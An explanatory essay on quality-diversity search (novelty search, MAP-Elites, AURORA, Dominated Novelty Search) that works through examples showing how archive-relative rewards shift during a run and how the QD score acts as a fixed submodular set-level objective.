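# Archive-relative novelty and the shifting effective objective of quality-diversity search

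## What do novelty search, MAP-Elites and AURORA reward?

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of optimisation methods that return a collection of solutions which are both good and different from one another, whereas ordinary optimisation returns only the best solution it can find. Many of its uses are in robotics. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) points out that a robot with a damaged leg can switch to a stored way of moving that spares the leg, with no new training. Novelty search (2008), which looks only for difference, is an ancestor of the family. MAP-Elites (2015) is the family's standard algorithm, and AURORA (2019) added a learned measure of difference. All three judge a new solution against a stored set of earlier ones, called the archive.

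They are also all forms of evolutionary search. The algorithm starts from a set of random candidates, for instance a few hundred settings of the connection weights in a small neural network that steers a robot. It runs each candidate and gives it a score. Selection then picks parents, usually favouring high scores, and mutation makes copies of them with small random changes. The algorithm tests the copies in the same way and repeats the cycle. Traditionally the score is a fitness, which measures how well the candidate does the task. The algorithm only has to run a candidate and measure the result, so it doesn't need an equation for the task.

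Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used a maze to show how fitness can mislead a search. A simulated robot has 400 time steps to get from a starting point to a goal. It has six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. Its fitness is 300 minus the distance between the goal and the place where it stops, so a robot that stops 40 units from the goal scores 260 in every generation. The maze has dead ends close to the goal. A robot that stops in one of them scores well and the search breeds from it, but the route out of the dead end runs through positions with lower scores.

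To reward difference instead, the algorithm needs to measure how far apart two candidates are. QD methods compare what the candidates do rather than their network weights, since very different networks can steer a robot to the same spot. A behaviour descriptor is a short vector that records what a candidate does. In the maze, it is the two coordinates of the robot's final position, so two robots stuck in the same corner have nearly the same descriptor however they got there.

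### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley replaced the fitness function with a novelty score and left the rest of the evolutionary algorithm as it was. The novelty score is the mean distance from a candidate's descriptor to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [ dist(d(x), d(μ₁)) + … + dist(d(x), d(μₖ)) ]

Here x is the candidate, d(x) is its behaviour descriptor, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k solutions in the reference set whose descriptors lie closest to it. The algorithm measures novelty against this reference set, which consists of the archive and often the current population. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 7, a candidate scores 4. In the maze experiments k was 15. Scores are higher in sparsely visited regions. The formula does not include the goal's position, so a robot that has reached the goal is scored in the same way as one that has never left the start. The program uses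 the goal only to stop the search when a robot comes within five units of it.

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple form of the novelty search loop. In each generation, the algorithm mutates members of the population to produce offspring, runs the offspring and records their descriptors. It pools the population, offspring and archive into one reference set, and scores the novelty of each member of the population and each offspring against that set. It then adds some of the offspring to the archive, either the most novel or a random sample, and keeps the most novel individuals from the combined population and offspring as the next population. The paper's maze runs used a population of 100 and 200 offspring per generation.

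Lehman and Stanley's original version replaces one individual at a time in a population of 250, and a candidate enters the archive if its novelty score exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 3.0. It drops by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and rises by 20% if more than four candidates enter over the same span. Any candidate also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. Entries are permanent and record where the search has been, so returning there brings little reward.

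In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal. The same algorithm did no better when it selected by fitness score (3 of 40 runs) than when it selected at random (4 of 40).

The novelty score depends heavily on the descriptor. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, varied the descriptor while keeping the harder maze. When it held 200 positions sampled along the robot's path (400 numbers instead of two), novelty search did about as well as before. When it held only the robot's fitness, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Under that descriptor, robots that stop at the same distance from the goal count as identical, even if they are in different parts of the maze. A robot in a dead end can therefore lower the novelty score of a robot on the opposite side of the goal that was following a promising route.

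### MAP-Elites and AURORA

Novelty search ignores quality, so a robot that falls over in an unprecedented way scores well. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) proposed MAP-Elites, an algorithm that rewards both novelty and quality. The user supplies a fitness function f and a descriptor with a few dimensions of interest, then divides each dimension into intervals to form a grid of cells. For robot designs, the fitness might be speed and the descriptor height and weight. Each cell holds at most one solution, the best found there so far, which is called its elite. One of Mouret and Clune's experiments used a 512 by 512 grid, with a neural network's connection cost on one axis and its modularity on the other.

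The algorithm first generates random solutions and puts each into the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping only the fittest in each cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates the elite there (or combines it with another), runs the offspring, and finds the offspring's cell. If that cell is empty or its elite has lower fitness, the algorithm stores the offspring there, replacing any existing elite. Otherwise it discards the offspring.

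One can write this replacement rule as a score:

r = 1 if the cell of d(x) is empty, or if f(x) > f(elite of that cell); r = 0 otherwise.

A slow robot gets a 1 if no earlier robot had its height and weight, while a much faster robot gets a 0 if its cell already holds an even faster one. Robots compete only within their cell, so a tall, heavy design never has to outrun a short, light one. Default MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly from the filled cells, regardless of fitness, so it favours one solution over another only through the replacement rule. The archive also serves as the population.

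In novelty search and MAP-Elites, a person chooses the behaviour descriptor before the search begins. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, introduced AURORA to remove that choice, because in a new environment, or with a new kind of robot body, nobody may know which features of behaviour are worth recording. AURORA collects raw sensor data from each trial, such as the whole trajectory of a projectile the robot has thrown. An encoder, which is a learned function, compresses these data into a short vector that serves as the behaviour descriptor. The algorithm trains the encoder on solutions the search has produced, and retrains it at intervals during the search. The admission rule is similar to that of MAP-Elites but doesn't use a grid. A solution enters the archive, which Cully calls a container, if nothing similar is there yet,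 and when two solutions are similar, the fitter one stays.

### Three meanings of "the objective"

Whether the objective of such a search moves depends on what the word refers to. The first candidate is the formal objective, the written scoring rule. Its general form is

r(x; A, d)

where x is the candidate, A the archive and d the descriptor. For novelty search r is the formula for ρ, and A stands for the whole reference set, since the current population counts as well. For MAP-Elites r is the replacement rule. A programmer writes r before the run starts. To change it, someone has to edit it, as Lehman and Stanley did in a small way between their two maze papers: in 2008 dist was the ordinary distance between two final positions, and in 2011 it was the square of that distance, which can reverse the order of two candidates when k is larger than one. Adding a solution to the archive is a different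 matter. It supplies the same rule with a new input. The same holds for retraining AURORA's encoder, provided that one counts d as an input to the rule. One could instead count the encoder as part of the rule, and then AURORA would rewrite its formal objective several times per run. Treating d as an input makes it possible to compare all three methods on the same terms.

With the archive A and the descriptor d fixed at their present values, the score depends only on the candidate x, so it ranks all possible candidates. The effective objective is this ranking at a given moment. Suppose a robot moves in a straight corridor, the descriptor is its stopping point, k = 1, and the reference set contains two earlier robots that stopped at 0 and 10. A candidate that stops at 4 scores 4, and one that stops at 12 scores 2, so the first ranks higher. If the reference set held only the robot at 0, they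 would score 4 and 12, and the second would rank higher. The formal objective is the same in both cases, but the effective objective differs. An ordinary fitness function, such as "300 minus the distance to the goal", takes neither an archive nor a descriptor as input, so it ranks candidates the same way throughout the run.

People who work on QD search also speak of the objective in a third sense, as something that the whole collection should achieve. A set-level objective is a score for a collection of solutions. The most common is the QD score, which Bendib and colleagues define as the sum of fitness over all filled cells:

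QD score = Σ f(elite of c), summed over every filled cell c

An archive with three elites of fitness 5, 3 and 2 has a QD score of 10. If a newcomer of fitness 4 displaces the elite of fitness 3, the score rises to 11, or to 14 if the newcomer fills an empty cell instead. Other such scores are coverage, the share of cells that the search has filled, and Mouret and Clune's global reliability, which they regard as the most important test of an algorithm like theirs. To calculate global reliability, researchers divide the fitness of each elite by the best fitness that any run of any algorithm has achieved in that cell, count a zero where the run found nothing, and average over the cells that at least one run has filled. Researchers use these scores to compare algorithms. The MAP-Elites loop does not compute them, and a candidate's admission depends only on its own cell.

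*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses "objective" more narrowly, to mean a target, usually a point or a set of points in the space of solutions, such as the optimum. It describes novelty search as having no explicit objective in this sense.

Mouret and Clune describe the selection pressures of novelty search as "more dynamic and thus harder to understand" than those of MAP-Elites, where, they say, only the number of filled cells and the performance in them change. Doncieux and colleagues also call the novelty criterion dynamic, and attribute some of the method's useful properties to this. Both remarks concern the effective objective, which is what the rule favours at a given time. They don't imply that the rule itself has been rewritten, and they leave open whether some score for the whole archive stays fixed.

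The effective objective can change for two reasons. Archive-driven change comes only from new archive contents while the descriptor stays fixed, and descriptor change comes from relearning the descriptor. Novelty search and MAP-Elites with a hand-made descriptor can show only archive-driven change, but both kinds can occur in the same AURORA run. A candidate's score in AURORA may fall because the search has since found similar behaviour, or because the encoder now places the candidate closer to behaviour that was already in the archive. The question is therefore which of the formal, effective and set-level objectives changes during a run, and how much of any change comes from the archive and how much from the descriptor.

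## How does the reward for one behaviour change as the archive fills?

If the descriptor stays fixed, a candidate's novelty score can change only when the reference set changes. In the earlier example of the robot in the corridor, suppose the corridor is now a line from 0 to 10 and k = 2. The archive holds three earlier robots, which stopped at 0, 1 and 2, and three new candidates stop at 3, 5 and 9.

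The candidate at 3 is 1 away from the robot at 2 and 2 away from the robot at 1, so it scores 1.5. The candidate at 5 scores 3.5 (distances 3 and 4), and the candidate at 9 scores 7.5 (distances 7 and 8). The search now explores the far end of the line and adds robots at 8.5 and 9.5 to the archive. Later it adds two more at 4.5 and 5.5. The table gives the scores at each stage, with the highest in bold.

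| Archive | Candidate at 3 | Candidate at 5 | Candidate at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | **7.5** |
| 0, 1, 2, 8.5, 9.5 | 1.5 | **3.25** | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4.5, 5.5, 8.5, 9.5 | **1.25** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The highest-scoring candidate is first the one at 9, then the one at 5, and finally the one at 3, although the candidates and the formula stay the same. The candidate at 3 starts in last place with a score of 1.5 and finishes in first place with 1.25, because the other two scores fall by more.

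### Why no score can rise while the reference set only grows

No score in the table ever goes up, and this holds for any reference set that only gains members. Let R be a reference set with at least k members, and let R⁺ contain all of R and some additions. To find the novelty score of x, one picks the k members with the smallest total distance to x and divides that total by k. Anyone picking from R⁺ can still pick the k members that were nearest in R, and may be able to do better. The smallest total can therefore stay the same or fall, but it can't rise:

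ρ(x; R⁺) ≤ ρ(x; R)

The argument holds for any distance function, provided that the distances between existing behaviours do not change. AURORA retrains its encoder, which changes those distances, so the result does not apply to it.

Let D be the distance from x to its current k-th nearest neighbour, and δ the distance from x to a new archive member. If δ is at least D, adding the member leaves the score of x unchanged. Otherwise the score falls by (D − δ)/k. The candidate at 5 had its second-nearest neighbour 4 units away, and the new robot at 8.5 is 3.5 units away, so its score drops by 0.5/2, from 3.5 to 3.25. The candidate at 3 already had two neighbours within 2 units, so the same addition did not change its score.

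Additions to the archive are more likely to lower the score of an isolated candidate. At the start, the second-nearest neighbour of the candidate at 9 was 8 units away, and an addition almost anywhere on the line would have lowered its score. Mouret and Clune regard this as a weakness of nearest-neighbour methods, because early in a run, when the archive is nearly empty, a candidate's "neighbours" may behave quite differently from it.

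As the archive fills, the gap between the best and worst scores of the three candidates also shrinks, from 6 to 0.75. Vargas, Murata and colleagues (2019) observe in *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* that stored points lie closer together in a larger archive, which makes the novelty score more sensitive to small differences. They also think people often overlook the rule that adjusts the threshold for entering the archive.

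Because of that rule, a candidate can become easier to admit even as its score falls. At the beginning, the candidate at 3 scores 1.5 and would miss Lehman and Stanley's initial threshold of 3.0. After 18 cuts of 5%, the threshold is about 1.19, and the candidate would enter with a score of 1.25. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026), which uses novelty search to generate optimisation landscapes, sets the threshold in advance. If the threshold is fixed and the reference set only grows, a candidate that falls short once can never enter.

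### What happens when the reference set also loses members

In most versions of novelty search, the reference set loses members because it includes the current population, which selection keeps replacing. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021), in *BR-NS*, therefore give both the reference set and the novelty function a generation number.

Suppose that the robots at 8.5 and 9.5 belonged only to the population, and that robots at 4.5 and 5.5 replace them in the next generation. The reference set is now 0, 1, 2, 4.5 and 5.5. The nearest neighbours of the candidate at 9 are 3.5 and 4.5 away, so its score rises from 0.5 to 4.0. The candidates at 3 and 5 score 1.25 and 0.5, as in the last row of the table. This time the highest-scoring candidate changes from 9 to 5 and back to 9.

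How far a score can recover depends on what the archive has kept. If the algorithm had copied the robot at 8.5 into the archive before it left the population, the candidate at 9 would score 2.0 instead of 4.0. The proof above also shows that adding the population to the archive cannot raise a score, so a candidate's score can rise and fall as the population changes but can never exceed its score against the archive alone. If archive entries are permanent, this upper limit never rises. For the candidate at 9, the limit is 7.5 while the archive holds 0, 1 and 2, and it falls to 3.75 once the archive also holds 8.5.

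Salehi and colleagues propose a way to measure such changes in a real run. They take the population of one generation, score it again with the novelty function of a later generation, and divide the new mean by the old one. They expect this ratio to average less than 1 for a good novelty function, since visited areas should become less novel. A second measure counts how often the old population's mean novelty later rises clearly above its lowest value. A high count means that visited areas keep becoming novel again, which can lead the search to return to them repeatedly, a problem known as cycling.

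### MAP-Elites accepts fewer and fewer candidates

In MAP-Elites, what a candidate can add depends on the elite already in its cell. Take a candidate of quality 7. If its cell is empty, storing the candidate raises the QD score by 7. If the cell already holds an elite of quality 6.5, the candidate adds only 0.5, and once the elite reaches 7 it adds nothing. With an empty cell counted as zero and no negative fitness values, the gain is

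gain(x; A) = max(0, f(x) − f(elite of x's cell))

Ranking candidates by this gain would produce reversals like those in novelty search. For example, a second candidate with quality 4 and a different, empty cell would at first rank below the first candidate, with a gain of 4 against 7. Once the elite of quality 6.5 occupies the first candidate's cell, the second candidate would rank higher, with a gain of 4 against 0.5.

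Plain MAP-Elites accepts a candidate that improves the archive by 7 in the same way as one that improves it by 0.5, although some later variants, such as CMA-ME, rank offspring by the size of the improvement. In plain MAP-Elites, the reward is 1 if a candidate would be accepted and 0 if not. As the archive fills, a candidate's reward can change from 1 to 0 but never back, because a filled cell never becomes empty and the fitness of its elite never falls. The acceptance set, meaning all the candidates that would get a 1, can therefore only shrink.

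MAP-Elites therefore never reverses a preference between two candidates. If both score 1 and one drops to 0, the other is preferred until it also drops to 0, when they tie again. Reversing the preference would require the lower score to rise from 0 to 1, which can't happen. In novelty search, the candidates at 5 and 9 swapped places even though neither score rose, because novelty scores can fall by different amounts.

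Choosing parents uniformly doesn't rank the elites either, because each elite's chance of being the next parent shrinks by the same amount as more cells fill.

### Local competition without a grid

MAP-Elites avoids reversals because its cells stay where they are. Without a grid, an algorithm needs another way to decide which solutions compete with each other. Evolution in simulated worlds tends to settle on whichever body is easiest to exploit. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving A Diversity Of Virtual Creatures Through Novelty Search And Local Competition*, wanted a single run to produce many kinds of well-adapted virtual creature instead. Mouret and Clune relate the argument that judging every creature on one scale, such as speed, would be like racing bacteria against bears. In novelty search with local competition (NSLC), a creature competes on performance only with creatures that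 resemble it.

NSLC gives each candidate the ordinary novelty score and a local competition score, which *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (2022) defines as the share of the k nearest neighbours that the candidate outperforms in fitness. A multi-objective algorithm then searches for the best trade-offs between the two. The neighbours can come from the population alone or from the archive as well, and *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) describes variants of both kinds.

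The local competition score can rise even when the reference set only grows. In the second row of the table, the nearest neighbours of the candidate at 5 are the robots at 2 and 8.5. If the candidate has a fitness of 6 and these neighbours have fitness 8 and 7, it outperforms neither and scores 0. If the archive then gains robots at 4.5 and 5.5, with fitness 3 and 4, these become the nearest neighbours. The candidate now outperforms both, so its local competition score rises to 1 although its own fitness has not changed. Its novelty score falls from 3.25 to 0.5.

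Mouret and Clune call the focus of this performance score "complex and ever-changing". The score compares each candidate with its neighbours, but the algorithm then compares scores across the whole population, so a candidate's chances of selection also depend on the size of performance gaps in distant regions. Solutions can also accumulate in one region, which pushes the search elsewhere until the other regions are just as crowded and the first is favoured again.

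NSLC did badly in Mouret and Clune's own comparison, where the task was to find small neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Over 20 runs per algorithm, MAP-Elites scored significantly higher on all four measures (p < 10⁻⁷), including coverage and global reliability. Even random sampling filled more cells than NSLC. Mouret and Clune could not explain this and wanted to test other parameter settings, and they described the data as preliminary. NSLC also differs from MAP-Elites in several ways besides its shifting scores, such as keeping a separate population and archive, so the experiment can't show that the shifting caused its poor results.

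### Dominated Novelty Search

*Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Faldor and colleagues, 2025) makes the fitness used for ranking depend on the other solutions present. It starts from a plain genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of fixed size N, adds a batch of offspring, ranks all the solutions by fitness and keeps the top N. To turn this into QD search, it adds one step before the ranking. A competition function takes the fitness and descriptors of all the solutions present and computes a competition fitness for each, which the algorithm then uses to rank them.

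MAP-Elites fits this scheme as a special case. Its competition function leaves the fittest solution in each cell with its original fitness and sets all the others to minus infinity, so they drop out. Dominated Novelty Search (DNS) uses a different function, with three steps for each solution:

1. Find all the solutions with higher fitness.
2. Measure the distance to each of them in descriptor space.
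3. Take the mean distance to the k nearest of them, or to all of them if there are fewer than k. If no solution is fitter, the competition fitness is infinite.

A solution therefore survives by being fit or by being far from anything fitter. For example, the same line with k = 2 and room for three solutions might hold one at 2 with fitness 9, one at 5 with fitness 6, and one at 9 with fitness 4. The solution at 2 has no fitter solution to be compared with, so its score is infinite. The solution at 5 has one fitter solution, 3 units away, and scores 3. The solution at 9 has fitter solutions 7 and 4 units away and scores 5.5, so it ranks second although it has the lowest fitness.

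An offspring now appears at 8.5. If its fitness is 5, it is a fitter rival of the solution at 9, whose score falls from 5.5 to 2.25. The offspring scores 5, and the solution at 9 is removed. If the offspring's fitness is 2, the other three scores don't change, and the offspring is removed with a score of 2. In ordinary novelty search, a new reference point at 8.5 would reduce the novelty of the solution at 9 regardless of fitness.

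Scores can also recover in DNS, because the population has a fixed size and loses members. Suppose the offspring with fitness 5 has joined the population at 8.5, and a later offspring with fitness 8, located at 8, displaces it. If mutation then produces another solution at 9 with fitness 4, its nearest fitter rival is 1 unit away instead of 0.5, and it scores 2.5 instead of 2.25. In the original version of DNS, these changes affect reproduction as well as survival, because only solutions with above-median competition fitness become parents.

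Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested DNS on simulated walking robots and on mazes, with ten runs per condition. Because DNS has no grid, they projected the final populations of all methods onto a fresh random grid and calculated the QD score and coverage there. The three walking tasks were Walker, Ant and Ant Blocks. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward fast without wasting energy, and the descriptor is how much of the time each foot touches the ground. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to save energy, and the descriptor is its final position; Ant Blocks adds obstacles to this task.

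DNS beat MAP-Elites on Walker and Ant Blocks (p < 10⁻³), but the two performed about equally well on Ant. The paper's explanation is that Ant's descriptor space fits a grid neatly, while the other two tasks have regions that no robot can reach, where MAP-Elites wastes cells. If so, DNS's advantage comes from not having a grid, and is little evidence of whether a shifting reward is better or worse than a steady one. DNS also beat two grid-free or adaptive methods, Threshold-Elites and Cluster-Elites, on all three tasks (reported p < 10⁻⁹). The paper's test can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻⁵ when comparing ten runs with ten, so this figure presumably comes from pooling the tasks.

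In the maze, the descriptor was a list of positions along the robot's path. DNS significantly outperformed MAP-Elites at every list length. It also outperformed the other two methods at every length, though its lead was not significant at 2 and 10 positions. Changing k made no significant difference in the one maze setting where k was varied.

Results from other groups are more mixed. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) tests DNS on a task in which the algorithm arranges coloured circles to imitate a picture. DNS covered 1.52% of the cells. Two methods that follow the gradients of the descriptor, and so can calculate which small change will alter the behaviour, covered 5.68% and 5.85%, while two others that don't use those gradients covered less than 0.5%. On a harder task with an image generator, DNS's solutions had negative quality on average, which gave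 it a negative QD score (about −9,300, against 13,400 for the best method).

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared DNS and NSLC with other methods on the circle task in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*. DNS reached a mean QD score of 1,143.7 over ten runs and NSLC reached 417.5, while the best method reached 5,677.7. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) compared DNS with a growing archive in two-player games such as Pong. DNS was significantly better on some measures of diversity, but the growing archive produced significantly stronger players in Pong and on one side of a pursuit game.

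Since DNS ranks the whole pool again at every update, any solution can later be removed unless nothing fitter exists. In MAP-Elites, only a better solution in the same cell can remove an elite, whereas in DNS a newcomer anywhere can displace a solution by taking the last available place. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) therefore studied entry and survival separately in *From Admission to Retention*, using a simulated arm and two walking robots, with parents chosen uniformly at random. In populations of 1,024, offspring of parents with a short line of ancestors were more likely to enter, but offspring of parents with a long line were more likely to still be there 1,000 generations later. These are correlations, and favouring parents with long lines on one of the robot tasks did no better than choosing parents at random.

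They also tried a version of DNS whose competition fitness included a solution's distance from a limited record of earlier solutions, including ones that DNS had already discarded. The score therefore depended partly on where the search had been. Giving this distance more weight lowered the final QD score. At a weight of 0.25, the QD score was between 95.8% and 98.9% of that of unmodified DNS, depending on the task, and at a weight of 1 it was between 60.9% and 78.5%. The loss came from lower coverage and very little from the fitness of the best solutions.

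## Is there a fixed objective for the archive as a whole?

The changing scores in novelty search and MAP-Elites might arise from an unchanging goal for the whole archive. Similarly, a stamp collector whose aim is always to own one of every stamp will pay for the first copy of a rare issue and nothing for the second. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search has no explicit objective. R. Paul Wiegand, a computer scientist at Winthrop University, argues that it has one, but that it only becomes visible at the level of the archive.

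### The case for abandoning objectives

Lehman and Stanley's argument in *Abandoning Objectives* starts from the idea that some steps towards a goal don't resemble it. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by first pushing their fingers further in, so a search that rewarded only progress towards free fingers would discard the move that works. Novelty search rewards any behaviour that differs from earlier ones, including such steps, without anyone having to know in advance which ones will matter.

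Besides the maze, they tested this on a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled an average of 4.04 metres, while those from a search that rewarded distance averaged 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based search travelled 6.8 metres. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley added 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs on each. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than fitness-based search, but both did worse as the mazes got harder, and neither was reliable on most mazes with a shortest route of more than 80 steps.

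The same chapter describes Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by choosing the ones they like. Users have found images of cars, faces and butterflies, mostly through ancestors that looked like something else. When researchers set those images as targets, the algorithm behind the site could not effectively evolve them again.

This evidence all concerns the goal of a task, such as reaching a point or walking far. It supports the claim that a search can do better at a task by ignoring the task's goal, but it doesn't settle whether novelty is itself an objective. Lehman and Stanley list the view that it is among the common objections, and answer that they use "objective" more narrowly, to mean a target in the search space. Novelty favours no particular area of that space. It is relative to the behaviours the search has already found, changes constantly, and has little to do with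 the experiment's actual goal. Lehman and Stanley expect the debate about the word to continue, but think that using one word for such different incentives hides the difference.

Usage in the field is looser than this. The journal article also describes novelty search as an algorithm that "explicitly maximizes novelty", and it reports another group's experiments as "optimizing novelty as the sole objective". Doncieux and colleagues call the novelty score an objective in passing. *Desperately searching for something*, a paper on novelty search in complex systems, takes the middle position that such a search has no objective function set in advance but does have "meta-objectives", one of which is diversity. The dispute is therefore partly about vocabulary and partly about whether one can write down a fixed score for the whole collection that the search is raising.

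### Covering and packing

Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, holds that novelty search looks for archives and not for individual candidates. If one watches the candidates, the search seems to wander off without end. The archive, in his view, is heading for a collection that covers the space as fully as possible without wasting entries on near-duplicates. He takes three definitions from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods:

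- An archive is an ε-cover of a space if every point in the space is less than ε from some member.
- It is an ε-packing if every two members are more than 2ε apart.
- It is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, so that it leaves no large gaps and no two members are within ε of each other.

For k = 1, a short argument supports him without any experiment. Suppose a candidate enters the archive only if its distance to the nearest member is more than ε. Then any two members are more than ε apart, so the archive is an (ε/2)-packing. Once no possible candidate can enter, every point lies within ε of some member, so (apart from exact ties) the archive is also an ε-cover. A full archive is therefore an ε-net. With larger k, the packing part of the argument fails because the score is an average. If k = 3 and the threshold is 0.45, a candidate with neighbours at 0.01, 0.7 and 0.7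 scores 0.47 and enters, although it almost duplicates an existing member.

An archive either is an ε-net or isn't, and very different archives can qualify. On a line from 0 to 4 with a threshold of 1.9, the archive {0, 2, 4} is full, and so is {1, 3}. The rule doesn't steer the search towards the smaller one. Covering and packing also conflict, because a new entry can only improve the cover but can't improve the packing and may make it worse. Wiegand calls them a pair of objectives but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other, so his account doesn't supply a single score for the archive.

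Wiegand's experiments test whether the archive converges. In an earlier paper, *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (2020), he found that it could, using a simplified algorithm that had no population and picked parents at random from the archive. The 2021 paper adds a population. In each generation, a few parents produce a larger number of children, and a child enters the archive if its novelty score against the archive passes a threshold. The children with the highest novelty scores relative to their siblings become the next parents. Candidates are points in an unbounded five-dimensional space, k is 3, the threshold is 0.45, and mutation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. Wiegand ran 50 trials of 500 generations for each of seven population settings, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32, and for a control group without a population.

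He treats a search as converged once his packing value exceeds his cover value. He argues that the algorithm is then filling in the region it has already enclosed and no longer discovering anything new. All the population settings converged within 500 generations. The control group did not, and curves fitted to its data suggested that it would take longer than any of the others. He attributes this to parents from a separate population possibly being far from the edge of the archive, where new discoveries can be made, while parents drawn from the archive at least sometimes come from that edge.

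He defines packing by the closest pair of members, so it should be half the smallest distance between any two, but he reports using half the largest. For an archive at 0, 1 and 10, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 5. This doesn't look like a slip in the wording, because the reported value rises during a run. The correct value could never rise, since adding members to an archive can't increase the smallest distance. The value that overtook the cover value therefore seems to have been half the width of the archive, which doesn't measure how evenly its members are spaced.

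The cover value is puzzling too. According to the paper, it is the largest distance from any point in a random sample to its nearest archive member, with the sample drawn from a box 100 units wide in each dimension. But for the setting with 2 parents and 8 children, the values are plotted on an axis that ends near 1.25. A run with that setting produces about 4,000 children, and balls of radius 1.25 around all of them would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of the box. The plotted values must therefore come from a smaller box or from a rescaling that the paper doesn't mention.

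Two design choices also limit how far the result carries over to ordinary novelty search. First, Wiegand measures distance between genotypes, which here are the five numbers that mutation changes, rather than between behaviours. This may affect how soon a search stalls, although he considers it unimportant because he is testing whether an objective exists, not what it looks like. In his space a typical mutation moves a child by about 0.2, less than half the threshold, while in a maze a tiny change to one connection weight can send a robot into a different corridor. Second, parents in his algorithm compete only with their siblings, not with the archive. Salehi and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that novelty measured against the population alone is less reliable and covers the space less evenly, so this choice may partly explain the early stalling.

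Wiegand's conceptual point still holds despite these problems: an archive can approach a well-defined state even if every individual score keeps changing. But the experiments don't establish that the archive approaches an ε-net, and we couldn't infer from convergence alone what score, if any, the search had been raising.

### MAP-Elites climbs the QD score

For MAP-Elites there is a definite answer. The QD score is a sum over cells, and a new candidate x can change only its own cell. Writing Q(A) for the QD score of archive A, and gain(x; A) for the gain from the previous section,

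Q(A with x) − Q(A) = gain(x; A)

The gain therefore equals the amount by which the QD score rises when the candidate joins the archive.

The gains in a run therefore always add up to the final QD score, whatever order the candidates arrive in. Suppose candidates of fitness 6.5 and 7 belong in one cell and a candidate of fitness 4 belongs in another. If they arrive in that order, their gains are 6.5, 0.5 and 4, which add up to 11. If the candidate of fitness 7 arrives first, its gain is 7 and the gain of the candidate of fitness 6.5 falls to 0, but the total is still 11.

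Plain MAP-Elites never calculates this gain, but when fitness is positive, it accepts exactly those candidates that raise the QD score, however slightly. The QD score is therefore a set-level objective that the search pursues implicitly. It stays the same function only while the descriptor and the grid are fixed, since relearning the descriptor could move solutions into different cells.

### Why a fixed set score gives changing rewards

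Two properties of the QD score explain why its marginal contributions behave as they do. A score F for collections is monotone if adding a solution never lowers it. It is submodular if a solution adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that contains the small one. In symbols, if every member of A is also in B, and x is in neither, then

F(A with x) − F(A) ≥ F(B with x) − F(B)

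Economists call this pattern diminishing returns. *MiA-Signature* (2026), which uses the same mathematics to select summaries of a long text, points out that the maximum over a growing set has both properties, and so does any sum of such maxima with non-negative weights. The QD score is such a sum, with one maximum per cell. A cell's elite is at least as fit in a larger archive as in a smaller one, so a newcomer has less to add.

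Any set score that gives less for a second copy of a solution than for the first must make a solution's reward depend on what is already in the archive. The reward therefore changes as the archive does. Suppose instead that each solution always contributed the same amount. The score of a collection would then be the sum of these amounts, and the best collection of 100 solutions would be the 100 with the largest amounts. If those were all slight variations of one fast gait, they would outscore every mixed collection.

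This undercuts much of Lehman and Stanley's argument that novelty is not an objective. They point out that novelty is relative to earlier finds and constantly changes, but both are also true of the gain in QD score, which comes from a fixed function. They also say that novelty favours no particular area, but neither does coverage, which counts every cell the same. Neither novelty nor coverage is an objective if an objective has to be a target area. Coverage clearly is one if a score for a whole collection counts as an objective, but it remains to be seen whether novelty can be derived from such a score.

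If a score is submodular, monotone and never negative, a collection built by always adding the item with the largest gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible for its size. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved this in a classical theorem that *MiA-Signature* cites. MAP-Elites doesn't inherit the guarantee, because it only accepts or rejects the candidates that mutation produces and never searches for the one with the largest gain.

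A candidate's contribution to a submodular score cannot rise as the archive grows. This also distinguishes MAP-Elites from novelty search with local competition, where a candidate's local competition score can rise from 0 to 1 merely because weaker neighbours have joined the archive.

### Writing the set score first

Recent work turns the problem around by starting from a score for the whole collection and deriving an algorithm from it. In December 2025 Hedayatian and Nikolaidis proposed the Soft QD Score, which needs no grid. They treat each solution as a lamp in behaviour space that is brighter the higher its quality. The value of a collection at a point b is the brightest light that reaches it,

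v(b) = the largest value of f(x) · exp(−‖b − d(x)‖² / 2σ²) over all x in the collection,

where σ sets how far the light carries. The Soft QD Score adds up v over the entire behaviour space, as an integral. With σ = 1, a solution of quality 8 gives a value of 8 at its own position and about 1.1 at a distance of 2. If a solution of quality 5 then appears at that second point, the value there rises to 5.

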